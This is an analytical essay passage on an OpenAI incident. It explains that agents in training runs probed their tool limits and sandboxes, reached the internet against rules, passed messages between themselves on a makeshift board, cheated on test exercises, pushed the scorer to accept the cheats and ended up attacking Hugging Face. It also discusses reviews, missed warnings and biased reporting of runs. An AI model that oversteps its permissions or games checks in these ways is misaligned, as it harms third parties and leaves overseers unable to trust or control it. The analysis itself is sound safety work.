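OpenAI's account fits selection better than random sampling. During a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly tried to search for hidden files and probe the limits of their tools. OpenAI says training then reinforced this behaviour, which may have made the model more likely to use similar methods in the tests. Severe forms of unauthorized communication also increased over a training run. OpenAI believes these began as a generalization from tasks that trained agents to work together.

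According to OpenAI's technical report, this began in May, when an agent in one training run received a spreadsheet task that needed files from the internet, which it could not access. The task was impossible by mistake, and the agent tried for a long time to get around the restriction. A few days later, in another run, an agent that lacked a file left a note asking other agents for it. Similar pressure led to rule-breaking in both runs, but the runs shared software, so they are not independent repeats.

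Impossible tasks mattered again in July. The test's 898 exercises included 198 (22 percent) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93 percent of the exercises that the agents discussed on their improvised message board. If difficulty had played no part, their share would probably have been closer to 22 percent.

METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the agents' behaviour separately. Their summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to cheat on every exercise within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept the cheats. According to OpenAI, this work earned them no reward, because its scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat. If training was responsible for the attack, it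 had earlier instilled habits that carried over to a new situation.

Chance affected what individual agents did. An action that each of 1,200 agents would take with a probability of one in 1,000 has about a 70 percent chance of happening at least once, and the message board let other agents copy it. A discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior* quotes one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part. Such variation among agents arises when trained models are used, and it can occur even if training never reached a rare region.

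OpenAI's explanation is an analysis after the event. A controlled test would retrain the research model with other seeds, and then again without the impossible tasks and the rewarded cheating. The outside review can't replace such a test. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. The training runs where OpenAI says the behaviour began fall outside that period.

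Other incidents could show whether the pattern is general. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants developers to log them and to investigate how the conditions of training and use produced the motives behind the worst ones.

### Undetected behaviour and unpublished runs

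Even conspicuous behaviour can go unnoticed. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* notes that the behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier. In late May, one OpenAI team saw some of the messages and the forbidden internet access, but the people who handled the July 5 security alert did not know what these meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. These agents wrote down much of what they were doing, which a scheming model would try to avoid.

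The tests described above could also miss backdoors, because Peng and colleagues counted only refusals of direct requests and Wang and colleagues used only 44 prompts.

Published work is also a biased sample. Researchers seldom report failed runs, and even *DACE*, which repeats its main safety comparison with three seeds, bases nearly all its other tables on one run each. Studies of emergent misalignment have the opposite bias, because researchers choose data they expect to cause harm. The rates they measure apply to those data and cannot be used to estimate rates in ordinary training.

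When developers discard bad runs, the public record understates how often training produces harmful models. Suppose that 2 percent of runs turned out harmful by chance, tests caught half of them, and developers quietly retrained whenever a model failed a test. About 1 percent of released models would then be harmful, but the public record would contain no runs identified as harmful.
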